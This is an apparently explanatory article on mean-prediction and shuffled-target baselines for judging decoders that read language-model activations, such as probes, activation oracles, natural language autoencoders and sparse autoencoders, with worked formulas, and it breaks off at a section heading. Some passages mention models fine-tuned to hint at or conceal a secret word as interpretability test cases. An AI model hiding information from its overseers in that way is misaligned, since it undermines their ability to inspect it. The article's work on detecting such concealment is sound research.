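# Shuffled-target and mean-prediction baselines for testing whether a decoder recovers content from activations

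## What a learned decoder is and what its score leaves open

Mean-prediction and shuffled-target baselines are two controls for judging a decoder, a model that learns to read information from a neural network's internal states. The decoder might output the speed of a simulated cart, the topic of a document, or a paragraph of English about what a language model was processing. A good score alone proves little, because a decoder can score well without using anything specific to the input. Researchers therefore compare its score with the score from giving the same answer for every input (the mean-prediction baseline) and the score its own answers get when matched to the wrong inputs (the shuffled-target baseline).

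A learned decoder takes activations as input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a vector (a list of numbers), often with several thousand entries. The activation carries information about the text so far and about what the model may write next, but people can't tell what that information is by looking at the numbers. Networks that process images or control robots also have activations, and neuroscientists face much the same problem with brain recordings.

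A decoder maps an activation to a target, which can be a label, a physical quantity, a text or another vector. Researchers train the decoder on activations whose targets they know, adjusting it until its outputs come close to those targets. They keep some examples out of training because a flexible decoder can memorise what it has seen. Each held-out example is called a row and consists of the activation $h_i$, the target $y_i$ and the decoder's prediction $\hat{y}_i$. An error measure gives the distance between $\hat{y}_i$ and $y_i$, and the decoder's score is the average error over the rows.

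How data is split between training and held-out sets matters more than it may seem. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study of probes on language-model activations, fits a probe to each layer on 80% of the training data and picks the best layer on the other 20%. It then refits the probe on all the training data and scores it once on the test data. Choosing the layer by test score would be a way of training on the test data. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) decodes physical quantities from simulated episodes of 100 steps. Neighbouring steps are almost identical, so the study keeps each episode whole, using 80% of episodes for training and 20% for testing.

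### Probes, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

The simplest decoder is a probe, a small model that takes an activation and outputs one label or one number. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider study world models, networks that predict how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. They freeze the world model and train a separate network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, for each quantity they want to decode, such as the angular velocity of a pole balanced on a cart. The target comes from the simulator, so the error is in physical units such as degrees, centimetres or metres per second.

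An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It takes one or more activations and a question as input and generates a text answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt with the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they rescale each activation to the length of the vector at its placeholder and add it to that vector. The training data, about a million examples, mix three tasks: questions about the instructions a model was given, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the point from which the activation came.

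The interesting tests differ greatly from that training. In one, Karvonen and colleagues took models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing method that uses the model's internals. The target is the secret word, and the score is accuracy.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, converts an activation into text and then converts the text back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the version developed at the AI company Anthropic. Its two halves, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and it writes a description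 made up of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer that produced the activation, receives only the description. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's final state into a reconstruction of the activation.

Training pushes that vector towards the original. With $z$ for the description, the two halves together minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

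where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it samples several descriptions, and the ones that lead to a smaller error earn a larger reward. In an NLA's row, then, the activation is both the input and the target. The method does not need a frontier model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains its baseline NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 500 rounds of reinforcement learning with a batch size of 256.

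Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the scoring step first brings both vectors to the same length, so the score is in effect a cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Denamganaï also notes that training compares a reconstruction only with its own target.

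Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or true. Any string of tokens will do if the reconstructor can turn it back into the vector, and in some of their early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Two additions keep the output in English. Before joint training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor both learn from summaries of the source text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. During joint training, a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the style of those summaries.

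The borrowed style can add content that did not come from the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that added to every starting summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After this first stage, the verbalizer reliably appended the sentence to its explanations, regardless of what the activation contained.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Confabulated details in NLA explanations are consistent with this. A low reconstruction error is therefore evidence that the text carried information about the activation, but it doesn't show that the text is accurate as an English reader would understand it.

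### Where a cosine of 0.7 can come from

A hypothetical decoder built on a language model takes the activation at the last token of a passage and writes a sentence about the passage. A separate model turns that sentence and a correct summary into embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). The cosine between the two embeddings averages 0.7 over a thousand held-out rows, which sounds respectable. For comparison, Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports a cosine of around 0.8 between activations and their reconstructions for a real NLA-like system.

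The average target could account for nearly all of the score. Embeddings of English sentences may have much in common just because they are English sentences. If every target, scaled to length one, has a component of 0.7 along some shared direction, then a decoder that always outputs this direction scores 0.7 without using the activation.

The decoder may also detect only the topic. For example, it could detect that a passage concerns medieval warfare and write the same stock sentence about it for every such passage. The same can happen with groupings less obvious than topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from different positions in a model's written reasoning, and warns that a probe could infer only the position and then predict the usual success rate there.

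A decoder can fill in details from prior knowledge. If it finds the Battle of Hastings in an activation, it can add the year 1066, because any capable language model knows the date. The correct year is therefore no evidence that the activation contained it. Activation oracles are especially prone to this problem because the question itself offers a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that an oracle asked directly whether a model thought its user was Russian could guess a plausible answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a related confound it calls text inversion, in which the oracle paraphrases the words near the activation and does not read any deeper state.

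Overlap between training and test data can also raise the score. If a held-out passage comes from the same document as a training passage, or is a lightly edited copy of one, the decoder can match the new activation to an old one and return the target it memorised. The output then depends on the activation, but the decoder uses the activation only to look up a stored answer, and its score will fall on documents that were not in the training data.

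Finally, the decoder may have recovered content specific to this activation, as its makers hoped. The score of 0.7 is compatible with any of these explanations or a mixture of them, and a mixture is by far the most likely.

### Two controls and two kinds of shuffle

The mean-prediction baseline tests whether the decoder beats a constant. It predicts the average of the training targets for every row. The margin is the baseline's error minus the decoder's error, so a positive margin favours the decoder. Suppose that in the imagined case, where the decoder's cosine is 0.7, the constant reaches 0.66. If the error is one minus the cosine, the baseline's error is 0.34 and the decoder's is 0.30, so the decoder's margin over a prediction that ignores the activations is only 0.04.

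A shuffle tests whether the predictions fit their own rows better than they fit other rows. We keep the thousand predictions, randomly reassign the targets, and compute the error on the mismatched pairs. The margin is the resulting increase in error, which is zero on average for a decoder that always gives the same answer. Suppose shuffling lowers our decoder's cosine from 0.70 to 0.45. Its error rises from 0.30 to 0.55, a margin of 0.25. This is consistent with its margin of 0.04 over the mean, because varied predictions can have large errors when paired with the wrong rows, while the mean is never far from any target. Reporting only the larger margin makes the decoder look better than it is.

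Both margins would also be positive for a decoder that recovers only the topic. Its answers would beat the overall average and fit their own rows better than random rows, which usually have other topics. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) compares correctly aligned embeddings of brain recordings with shuffled ones, and interprets a substantial advantage for the aligned embeddings as showing that decoding depends on evidence specific to the example. This inference is weaker when the shuffled partners are less similar to the correct ones.

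Denamganaï's experiment on one released NLA shows how much the result depends on what a true account of an activation is compared with. True accounts beat accounts from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They beat fluent accounts with a single claim made false 60.2% of the time (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%.

The word "shuffled" also covers two different procedures. The shuffled-pairing baseline, just described, keeps the trained decoder fixed and changes only which target each prediction is scored against, so it tests the predictions of one particular decoder. In shuffled-target retraining, researchers randomly reassign the targets among the training rows, train a new decoder on the scrambled pairs, and score it on held-out rows whose targets are intact. This tests the training procedure by showing what score it yields when the activations and targets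 have no real connection to learn.

A control's name is a poor guide to which of the two kinds a report has used. The "shuffled-token control" in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) is of the pairing kind. The paper's method decodes a list of 50 candidate tokens from the activations of the language model DeepSeek V3, and a second model judges whether the right answer is among them. The control swaps in the list from another example of the same task but still scores it against the original answer. The share of correct first choices drops from 74.6% to 0.6% over 350 examples. The "random baseline" in *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) assigns shuffled brain signals to the true test sentences and runs them through the same decoding pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) swaps the input as well. It uses a written explanation of a network's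 feature to predict how active the feature will be on each token. The predictions correlate with the real activity at 0.331, but at only 0.013 when the explanations are shuffled.

By contrast, the "shuffled-label control" in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged, so it is a retraining control. The "shuffled-target control" of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also involves retraining, but their control probe takes the simulator's true state as input instead of a world model's activations. It therefore gives a single baseline for all their models, but does not show what a probe on a particular model's activations would score after training on shuffled targets.

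The two procedures produce different scores. A fresh decoder that finds no connection between activations and targets can do little better than predict something near the training average, so its error tends to be close to that of the mean prediction, or higher if the decoder has memorised noise. Under shuffled pairing, the finished decoder still makes varied, specific predictions, and each mismatch lowers its score. In the imagined case, a retrained control might well score close to 0.66, while the shuffled pairing scores 0.45.

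Shuffled pairing also takes only seconds once the predictions exist, whereas retraining requires a full training run for every shuffle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each for the reinforcement learning of a single NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so repeating that hundreds of times is impractical. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026), which decodes behaviour from recordings of brain activity, runs 1,000 shuffles, but each time it refits a linear regression on compressed data, which is far simpler than the decoder under test. A more flexible model trained on the same shuffled targets could have given a different chance level.

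## Choosing and scoring the mean prediction

The mean-prediction baseline gives one answer for every row, and the error measure determines which answer is best. For squared error it is the mean. If $c$ is the constant and $\bar y$ the average of $n$ targets, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i \lVert y_i - c\rVert^2 = \frac1n\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar y - c\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term is zero because deviations from the mean sum to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the targets, $V_y$ (for vectors, the sum of the entries' variances), which does not depend on $c$. The second term is the squared distance from $c$ to the mean, which is zero only when $c$ equals the mean.

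The best constant prediction depends on the error measure. The targets 1, 2 and 9 have a mean of 4 and a median of 2. Predicting the mean gives an average squared error of 12.7, compared with 16.7 for the median. But the median has the lower average absolute error, 2.7 compared with 3.3. A researcher who reports absolute error and uses the mean as the baseline has therefore chosen one that is easier to beat than the median.

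For labels scored by accuracy, the best constant prediction is the most common label. If 80% of the reviews in a test set are positive, a sentiment probe has to beat 80%. If the probe outputs probabilities and is scored by log loss, the best constant prediction assigns each label a probability equal to its frequency.

### Fraction of variance explained

A squared error is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, divides the decoder's error by the error of the mean prediction:

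$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is how much lower the decoder's error is than the mean prediction's error, as a fraction of the latter. An FVE of 1 means the decoder's predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the mean. FVE is negative when the decoder does worse than the mean, which can easily happen if its guesses are varied but wrong.

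Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use FVE to track the training of their NLAs, with the activation itself as the target. FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised start on summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Their NLA for Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71, so its squared error fell from 62% to 29% of the squared error from predicting the mean. The improvement is smaller in terms of distance. The root-mean-square distance between an activation and its reconstruction is still about 54% of what the mean would give, because the square root of 0.29 is about 0.54.

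FVE also grows more slowly as training continues. It rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

Comparing FVE across models is risky because their activations differ in variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. They caution that differences between the models make this hard to interpret. FVE is more useful for comparing stages of one training run, or two decoders on the same activations.

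Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often reports one minus FVE instead, so lower is better. An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) calculates this score by dividing the SAE's squared error by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation.

### Training mean or test mean

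The formula leaves open which rows supply the mean. A fair prediction can use only the training targets, whose average we can call $m$. On test targets with average $\bar y$, the identity at the start of this section gives $m$ an error of

$$V_y + \lVert m - \bar y\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is negligible when both sets of rows are large and come from the same source. It matters when the test rows come from a different kind of text.

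The training data of the Claude NLAs, for instance, was about 95% text resembling pretraining data, and most of the rest was chat transcripts. Suppose such a decoder is evaluated on chat alone. The training mean is close to the average for ordinary documents, but the decoder has trained on enough chat to distinguish it from other text, and could output the average chat activation for every row. If $V_y = 0.4$ and the squared distance between the two means is 0.1, the baseline that predicts the training mean has an error of 0.5 and the decoder has an error of 0.4. The decoder's FVE is then 0.2, although it has detected only that the text is chat, which is true of every row in the test.

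Using the test mean in the denominator removes this gain, and the same decoder scores exactly 0. The objection is that the test mean is computed from the answers, so no real predictor could match it. This matters a little for small test sets, because the variance around a sample's own mean is on average $1 - 1/n$ times the true variance. That makes it 10% too low for ten independent rows but only 0.1% too low for a thousand. I would use the test mean as the stricter default and also report the score with the training mean, since a gap between the two scores is a sign that the domain has shifted.

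Published scores differ in which data the mean comes from. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), a study of one dictionary shared by several language models, takes it from the evaluation data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses the training mean.

It can also make sense to use a mean that comes from neither set. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an NLA still works after the model it was built for is fine-tuned. They computed the mean and variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and used both for every fine-tuned version. Because the error is always divided by the same variance, FVE changes only when the error does, which makes the versions comparable. For Llama 3.3 70B, FVE fell by 0.31 on average on prompts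 about the behaviour the fine-tuning had taught, and by only 0.075 on neutral prompts.

With this design, a score of zero no longer always corresponds to predicting the mean of the rows under test. If $\sigma^2$ is the fixed variance and $V_y$ the variance of those rows, a constant equal to their mean scores $1 - V_y/\sigma^2$. The study used ten prompts of each type, with activations from four positions in each prompt. Ten prompts about one behaviour could well produce activations closer together than those from ten unrelated prompts. If their variance were half of $\sigma^2$, the constant would score 0.5.

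The same effect could explain why FVE rose by about 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on a secret word. The NLA may have reconstructed those activations better, but a modest fall in their variance could also produce the rise, even if the NLA got no better at telling one row from another. Computing a second FVE with each model version's own mean and variance would distinguish between these explanations.

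### Centring, cosine and length

Activations from one model usually share a large component, and the score a constant prediction can reach depends on its size. Blasi Núñez and colleagues mention this component as a reason an NLA may struggle with differences between activations, since subtraction removes it.

Take activations of length one whose mean vector $m$ has squared length 0.5. Their average squared length is 1, so their variance is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The constant with the highest average cosine points along $m$, and that cosine equals the length of $m$, which is $\sqrt{0.5}$ or about 0.71. (If the activations had different lengths, we would first scale each to length one and then average.)

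The raw mean has a squared error of 0.50. Many pipelines rescale predictions to length one before scoring them, which raises the mean's error to $2 - 2 \times 0.71$, or 0.59. The mean is shorter than length one because the activations point in different directions outside their shared component, and rescaling makes it too long.

Some scores divide the decoder's error by the average squared length of the activations without first subtracting the mean. Predicting only the component that the activations share is enough to raise an uncentred score like this. The table compares it with FVE for the same activations.

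| Prediction | Average cosine | Squared error | Uncentred score | FVE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero vector | undefined | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Raw mean | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mean rescaled to length one | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Decoder output of length one, cosine 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The most worrying score is the raw mean's 0.5. A reader who sees "50% of variance explained" will assume that the decoder tells activations apart, but here predicting the same vector for every activation achieves that score.

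Cosines are no easier to interpret, because converting one to an FVE requires the length of the mean or the cosine of the best constant prediction. For unit vectors, the cosine of about 0.8 that Chalnev reports for an NLA-like system corresponds to a squared error of about 0.4. That gives an FVE of 0.2 if the mean's squared length is 0.5, and an FVE of 0.5 if the mean's squared length is 0.2.

The cause of the negative FVE in the third row of the table also affects real NLA scores. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rescale both the activation and its reconstruction, so the error is proportional to one minus their cosine, but they leave the mean in the denominator at its natural length. The denominator is therefore based on a prediction that the scoring step would have rescaled. In our example, a decoder that always outputs the mean scores −0.17, and it would need a cosine of 0.75 to reach zero.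 This makes the test slightly harder for the decoder, which is safer than making it easier. *VERS* (2026), which uses an NLA to steer a reasoning model, likewise measures its error against the variance of the rescaled activations.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, use the uncentred version. They study how long a piece of information persists in a model's activations as the model reads, and use publicly released SAEs to identify the pieces. To check that these SAEs are good enough, they divide the reconstruction error by the sum of squared activation lengths and subtract the result from one. They call this explained variance, "as is customary", but note that it is the fraction of the squared norm that the SAE recovers. It stays above 0.7 at every layer of five language models and above 0.8 at most layers. Those figures may support their use of the SAEs, but they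 can't be compared with an NLA's FVE of 0.7 without knowing how much the mean alone would recover.

Scores based on a model's behaviour can also have a misleading zero point. Researchers often put the reconstructed activation back into the model and measure how much its next-word predictions worsen. They then report the share of the damage avoided, relative to replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues warn that zeros damage the model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million dictionary entries, scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ognev and colleagues replace the activation with its mean instead of zeros, which is the behavioural counterpart of centring.

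### A few very large activations

Squared error weights long vectors heavily. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first one in the text, have activations ten to a hundred times longer than the others. If one token in a thousand has an activation a hundred times longer than the rest, its squared length is 10,000 times larger and makes up about 91% of the total, so an uncentred score over those tokens depends mostly on that one.

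Whether this raises or lowers the score depends on how well the decoder reconstructs the large activations. The SAEs in the study by Cagnetta and Acevedo reconstruct them badly. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, tokens with these activations accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The researchers therefore removed every token whose squared length exceeded 20 times the layer's median. This excluded less than 1% of tokens in every model and changed the score by less than 0.03 in every model except Qwen3-8B.

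Delisle and Tan found the opposite problem. Their SAEs reconstruct the large component almost perfectly, and the good result hides errors everywhere else. They do subtract the mean, but centring is not enough here, because a few extreme vectors also inflate the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the decoder gets it nearly right, then the unexplained share of everything outside it is roughly

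$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{FVE}}{1 - w}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The total-variance figure understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

Dropping the first token sometimes solves this. It reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, so applying the same rule to both models would give a meaningful score for only one of them. It is more reliable to recompute FVE after removing the dominant direction from both targets and predictions.

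Scaling every activation to length one, as NLA training does, also limits how much any one row can add to the error. No row's squared error can then exceed 4, the value for two unit vectors pointing in opposite directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a long tail of errors caused by rare, very long vectors in Gemma 3 27B, and had added a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward to compress it. Once they scaled the vectors, the logarithm no longer served that purpose. However, scaling makes the score ignore length and any information it carries.

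### Means for each topic, token or position

If the first token's activation is always huge and nearly the same, a baseline that predicts one mean for the first position and another for all other positions could explain most of the variance. This would be a stronger baseline than a single constant, and it would still use only the token's position and no information from the activation being tested.

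The same idea works for any property that divides rows into groups. The variance of the targets splits into the variance between the group means and the variance within the groups. If the first part is a share $B$ of the total, predicting each row's group mean gives an FVE of $B$, and the decoder's score relative to that stricter baseline is

$$1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{FVE}}{1 - B}.$$

Suppose topic accounts for 40% of the variance and the decoder's FVE is 0.5. The topic means leave 60% of the variance unexplained and the decoder leaves 50%, so the decoder's score against the topic means is $1 - 0.5/0.6$, or about 0.17. A decoder with an FVE of 0.35 would be less accurate than the topic means.

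Which groups to use depends on the claim. Topic means are needed to test whether a decoder recovers a particular fact in a passage, but not whether it recovers what the passage is about, since topic is part of what it is then supposed to recover. Token and position means are worth checking for almost any claim, because token and position can explain a lot of the variance for reasons unrelated to the model's processing. In the model Cagnetta and Acevedo study in theory, an activation at the input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so a table of averages for each token at each position would score an FVE of 1 without any decoder. The table does worse in later layers, where the model mixes in context, but how much worse has to be measured.

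Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract two such means when they compare activations at different distances within a text. They first subtract the average activation at each position over 500 samples. Activations far apart in the same text remained similar after this step, more so in deeper layers, but the similarity disappeared when the researchers also subtracted each text's own average. Much of what distant activations had in common was therefore a single vector per text. The researchers add that this vector may carry information relevant to the whole text.

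Group means are harder to estimate than the overall mean. They should come from training rows, because if a group has only one test row, its test-set mean is that row's target, and no decoder can beat the baseline on that row. Averages over a few training rows are noisy, which weakens the baseline. A token that never appeared in training has no average, so the overall mean is a sensible fallback. When the groups are documents and the test uses new documents, there are no training rows to average, and shuffling targets within each document is a more practical control.

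*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a related baseline that forms its groups from the activations themselves. It runs k-means, a method that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters, and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. The comparison uses 10 million activations from Wikipedia text and about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters. Because this baseline uses the activation, it can't show that a decoder ignores its input. It measures how much of the score a very short message could achieve, since naming one of 32,000 clusters takes about 15 bits. An NLA should beat it comfortably because its descriptions run to hundreds of tokens.

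### A constant for text

Sentences can't be averaged, so for a decoder that writes text, the nearest equivalent of the mean prediction is one generic description used for every row, chosen to score as well as possible on the training rows. One way to find it is to take a few hundred training descriptions, score each against all the other training targets, and keep the best. A vague sentence that the researcher makes up will usually score worse, which makes the decoder look better than it should.

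For an NLA, the researcher gives the reconstructor the same description for every row and compares the resulting vector with all the test activations. Its FVE can't exceed 0 when the denominator uses the test mean, because no constant vector has a lower squared error than that mean. The mean vector is therefore the stricter baseline, and the generic description adds nothing as a test of the reconstruction. Likewise, if the targets are text embeddings, no fixed sentence can have a lower squared error than the average embedding.

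The generic description matters most when a person or another language model judges the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check the claims in NLA explanations against the source text, and found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about specific details. A fixed description made only of safe, broad themes might therefore have a sizable share of its claims marked correct. The description should have the same format and length as the decoder's output, so that style doesn't affect the judge's score.

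The constant description must have the same length limit as the decoder, even when the scoring is simple. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to describe how 20 fine-tuned versions of a model differed from the original, each of which had learned to conceal one secret word. A description counted as a hit if it contained the word. The NLA often wrote "book" whichever version it was describing, so the version whose secret was "book" had a high hit rate. A constant description containing "book" would score 100% on that version but 5% averaged over all 20. Without a length limit, a constant list of all 20 words would score 100% on every version.

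With an activation oracle, the baseline can give each question its own fixed answer, because the question is available without the activation. If 70% of the correct answers to one yes-or-no question are "yes" and 70% of those to another are "no", giving the more common answer to each scores 70%. If the two questions came up equally often, giving the same answer to both would score only 50%, and an oracle that had learned only the usual answer to each question would beat that baseline by 20 points.

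## Scoring predictions against shuffled targets

The shuffled-pairing baseline leaves the decoder's predictions as they are and moves only the targets.

### How to mismatch the rows

The shuffled-target baseline gives each of the $n$ held-out rows another row's target and computes the score exactly as before. It repeats this with new reassignments and averages the results. If the target is a vector, the baseline moves it whole, because shuffling its entries separately would produce vectors unlike any real target and make the baseline too easy to beat.

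A derangement is a reassignment that gives no row its own target. An ordinary random shuffle leaves one row in place on average, however many rows there are. This hardly matters with a thousand rows, but with ten, an average of a tenth of the supposedly mismatched pairs are still matched. A simple way to get a derangement is to put the rows in random order and give each one the next row's target, with the last row taking the first row's. With $n$ rows, shifting the targets by each distance from 1 to $n-1$ covers every mismatched pair exactly once.

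Squared error and cosine can be averaged directly over all the mismatched pairs. A thousand rows give 999,000 pairs, which take seconds to score. If a language model has to judge each pair, only a few derangements are practical. A single derangement can mislead on a small test set. For example, when targets are single numbers, the correlation between the predictions and randomly reassigned targets has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.03 for a thousand rows but 0.16 for forty.

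The random order matters too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a control that shifted a probe's test rows by one place instead of shuffling them. It scored 0.163, above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from two positions in the same document and shared the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score back to chance. An inflated baseline makes the decoder's margin too small, which isn't always a conservative error. Dingeto was using the probe to show how few specific facts the activations held, so this error would have favoured the paper's conclusion.

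Different rows sometimes have the same target. In a yes-or-no task, about half the mismatched pairs may share a label. These pairs should stay in, since chance performance includes accidental agreement. If we swapped targets only between rows with different labels, a perfect probe would score 0% on the shuffled targets, although guessing would score about 50%.

### Correcting a similarity score for its floor

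With a similarity score such as cosine, the average over mismatched pairs is the floor. Dingeto uses it to rescale the score:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

The result is 0 when correct pairs score no better than mismatched ones, and 1 when the predictions are perfect. The hypothetical decoder from the first section, with a cosine of 0.70 and a floor of 0.45, scores $0.25/0.55$, or about 0.45.

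For vectors of length one, the average cosine over all pairs equals the dot product of the average prediction and the average target, so the floor is close to zero when either average is near zero. Dingeto uses a centred cosine, and on 598 passages of web text the floor for a released NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B was −0.001. The NLA's corrected score of 0.84 is therefore practically the same as its centred cosine.

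The correction is older than NLAs. *BERTScore* (2019) compares two texts through the embeddings of their tokens. Its raw scores fall in a narrow range, so the paper uses the same formula to subtract the average score of a million randomly paired sentences from a large web crawl. This floor is computed separately for each language and embedding model. The correction only makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change the ranking of systems.

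A floor computed on general web text can be too low for a particular test. *RECOM* (2026) compares language models' answers to open-ended questions from Reddit. Their raw BERTScores range from 85.3% to 86.6%, but a random derangement, which mismatches every answer, still scores 84.2%. After the standard correction, the real answers score 19.8% to 26.6% and the mismatched answers score 13.8%, presumably because answers to Reddit questions resemble each other more than random web sentences do. Using 84.2% as the floor instead would lower the real answers' scores to between about 7% and 15%.

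Even when real answers score far above the floor, the score may not show which version of a decoder is better. In the same study, cosine similarity separated real from mismatched answers with an effect size above 2 (the averages were more than two standard deviations apart), but the effect size between models was below 0.1.

Averaging the floor over all targets can also hide the ones that are easy to hit. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked their NLA descriptions of fine-tuned models against every secret word, which gives a grid with the correct pairs on the diagonal and the mismatched pairs everywhere else. False mentions were rare except for "book" and "song". For Qwen2.5-7B, 40% of the descriptions of models with some other secret contained "book". If each of the other 19 words had a false-mention rate of 1%, the average floor would be about 3%. A hit rate of 45% on "book" would then look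 impressive, although it is only five points above that word's own floor.

The floor must also use the same number of attempts as the real score. In this test, a description counted as a hit if any of four samples contained the word, and taking more samples raises both the hit rate and the false-mention rate.

### What the shuffle margin measures

For squared error, we can work out exactly how the shuffle margin relates to the margin over the mean. Let $\bar p$ be the average prediction and $\bar y$ the average target over the test rows. The difference between prediction $i$ and target $j$ has three parts:

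$$\hat y_i - y_j = (\hat y_i - \bar p) - (y_j - \bar y) + (\bar p - \bar y).$$

Four quantities describe the averages. $V_p$ is the variance of the predictions, $V_y$ is the variance of the targets, and $b^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar y\rVert^2$ is the squared offset between their means. The last is the covariance of predictions with their own targets, summed over the entries of the vector:

$$C = \frac1n\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar p)\cdot(y_i - \bar y).$$

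Squaring the difference and averaging over the correct pairs gives

$$E_{\text{matched}} = V_p + V_y + b^2 - 2C.$$

If we average over all $n^2$ pairs instead, every prediction meets every target once. The deviations of the targets sum to zero, so the covariance term disappears and the average is $V_p + V_y + b^2$. This still includes the $n$ correct pairs, and leaving them out adds a small correction:

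$$E_{\text{mismatched}} = V_p + V_y + b^2 + \frac{2C}{n-1}.$$

Subtracting the matched error gives the shuffle margin. The mean prediction has an error of $V_y$, so the two margins are

$$\text{shuffle margin} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,2C, \qquad \text{margin over the test mean} = 2C - V_p - b^2.$$

With many rows, the factor $n/(n-1)$ is close to 1 and the margins differ by $V_p + b^2$. The shuffle margin depends only on how much predictions and targets vary together, because an offset or excessive spread in the predictions adds equally to the matched and mismatched errors. Both still count against the decoder in the comparison with the mean, whose error contains only the spread of the targets. A decoder therefore beats the shuffle and loses to the mean whenever $2C$ is positive but smaller than $V_p + b^2$.

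We can check these formulas with a perfect decoder, whose predictions equal the targets. $V_p$ and $C$ then both equal $V_y$, and the offset is zero. The matched error is 0, the mean's error is $V_y$, and the mismatched error over all pairs is $2V_y$. The mismatched error is twice the mean's error because it compares two targets that each deviate from the average, whereas the mean's error includes only one target's deviation. So even for a perfect decoder, half of the shuffle margin comes from the shuffled baseline being worse than predicting the mean.

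If the offset is zero, the condition for beating the mean becomes a condition on the correlation $\rho = C/\sqrt{V_p V_y}$:

$$\rho > \frac12\sqrt{\frac{V_p}{V_y}}.$$

A decoder whose predictions vary as much as the targets needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the mean, but any positive correlation is enough to beat the shuffle. Predictions that stay closer to the average have a smaller $V_p$, so they need a lower correlation to beat the mean.

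### Five rows worked through

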